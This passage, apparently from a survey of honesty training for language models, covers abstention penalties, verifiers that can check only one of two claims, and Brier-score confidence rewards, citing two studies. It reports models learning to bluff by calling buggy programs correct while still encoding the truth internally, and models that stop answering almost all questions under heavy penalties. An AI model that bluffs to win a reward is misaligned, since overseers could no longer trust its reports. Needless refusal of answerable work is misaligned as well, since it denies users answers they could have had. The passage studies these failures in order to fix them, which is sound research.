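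Penalising wrong answers may not teach a model to answer only when it is likely enough to be right. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors. The model was initially right on 70% of the problems it answered, so with a penalty of about 2.3, answering would earn the same on average as abstaining. In a run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of problems, though a well-calibrated model would still have answered the easy ones, on which it was more than 90% likely to be right.

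They also studied tasks in which the verifier can confirm only one of two claims. A model reviewing a program can say the program is correct, which tests cannot prove, or that it has a bug, which a working counterexample proves. Suppose the claim "correct" always earns $b$ points and a valid counterexample earns $r$. If the model's counterexamples work with probability $p$, then calling a buggy program correct earns more on average than trying to show the bug whenever $b > pr$. For example, if $b$ and $r$ are both 1 and $p$ is 0.7, calling the program correct earns 1 point, while an honest attempt at a counterexample earns 0.7 on average.

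In seven sets of experiments on logic, code and mathematics, the unchecked answer had not taken over by the end of any run with $pr/b$ above 1. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also recovered, because training made the model better at producing valid evidence. On one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a real check recovered, while all four runs given random rewards with the same initial average ended with the model bluffing. Models that had learned to bluff on this task still encoded the difference between true and false claims, since a probe of their internal activations could separate the two.

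Raising the reward for finding bugs too far caused the opposite error. Before training, two code models labeled 80% and 74% of correct programs as correct. After training with $pr/b$ at 3, they labeled only 45% and 52% as correct.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can instead ask for an answer together with a confidence level. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

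$$R = v - (c-v)^2,$$

where $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the model's stated confidence. The subtracted part is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

If an answer has probability $a$ of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating exactly that probability. The expected reward is then $a^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other confidence penalties would remove this incentive to choose the likeliest answer. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, an answer with an accurate stated confidence of 50% would earn −0.19 on average. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

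Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The last two columns show the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other datasets |
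|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The binary reward lowered calibration error on HotpotQA, where the model became more accurate, but raised it on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and roughly halved it elsewhere, with little loss of accuracy.

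The model trained only on correctness was never trained to state its confidence, which may explain part of the difference. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict when that model's answers were right. This lowered the calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, but required running a second large model. Both methods learn from the same correctness labels, so a faulty verifier would also train the model to be confident in the wrong answers the verifier accepts.
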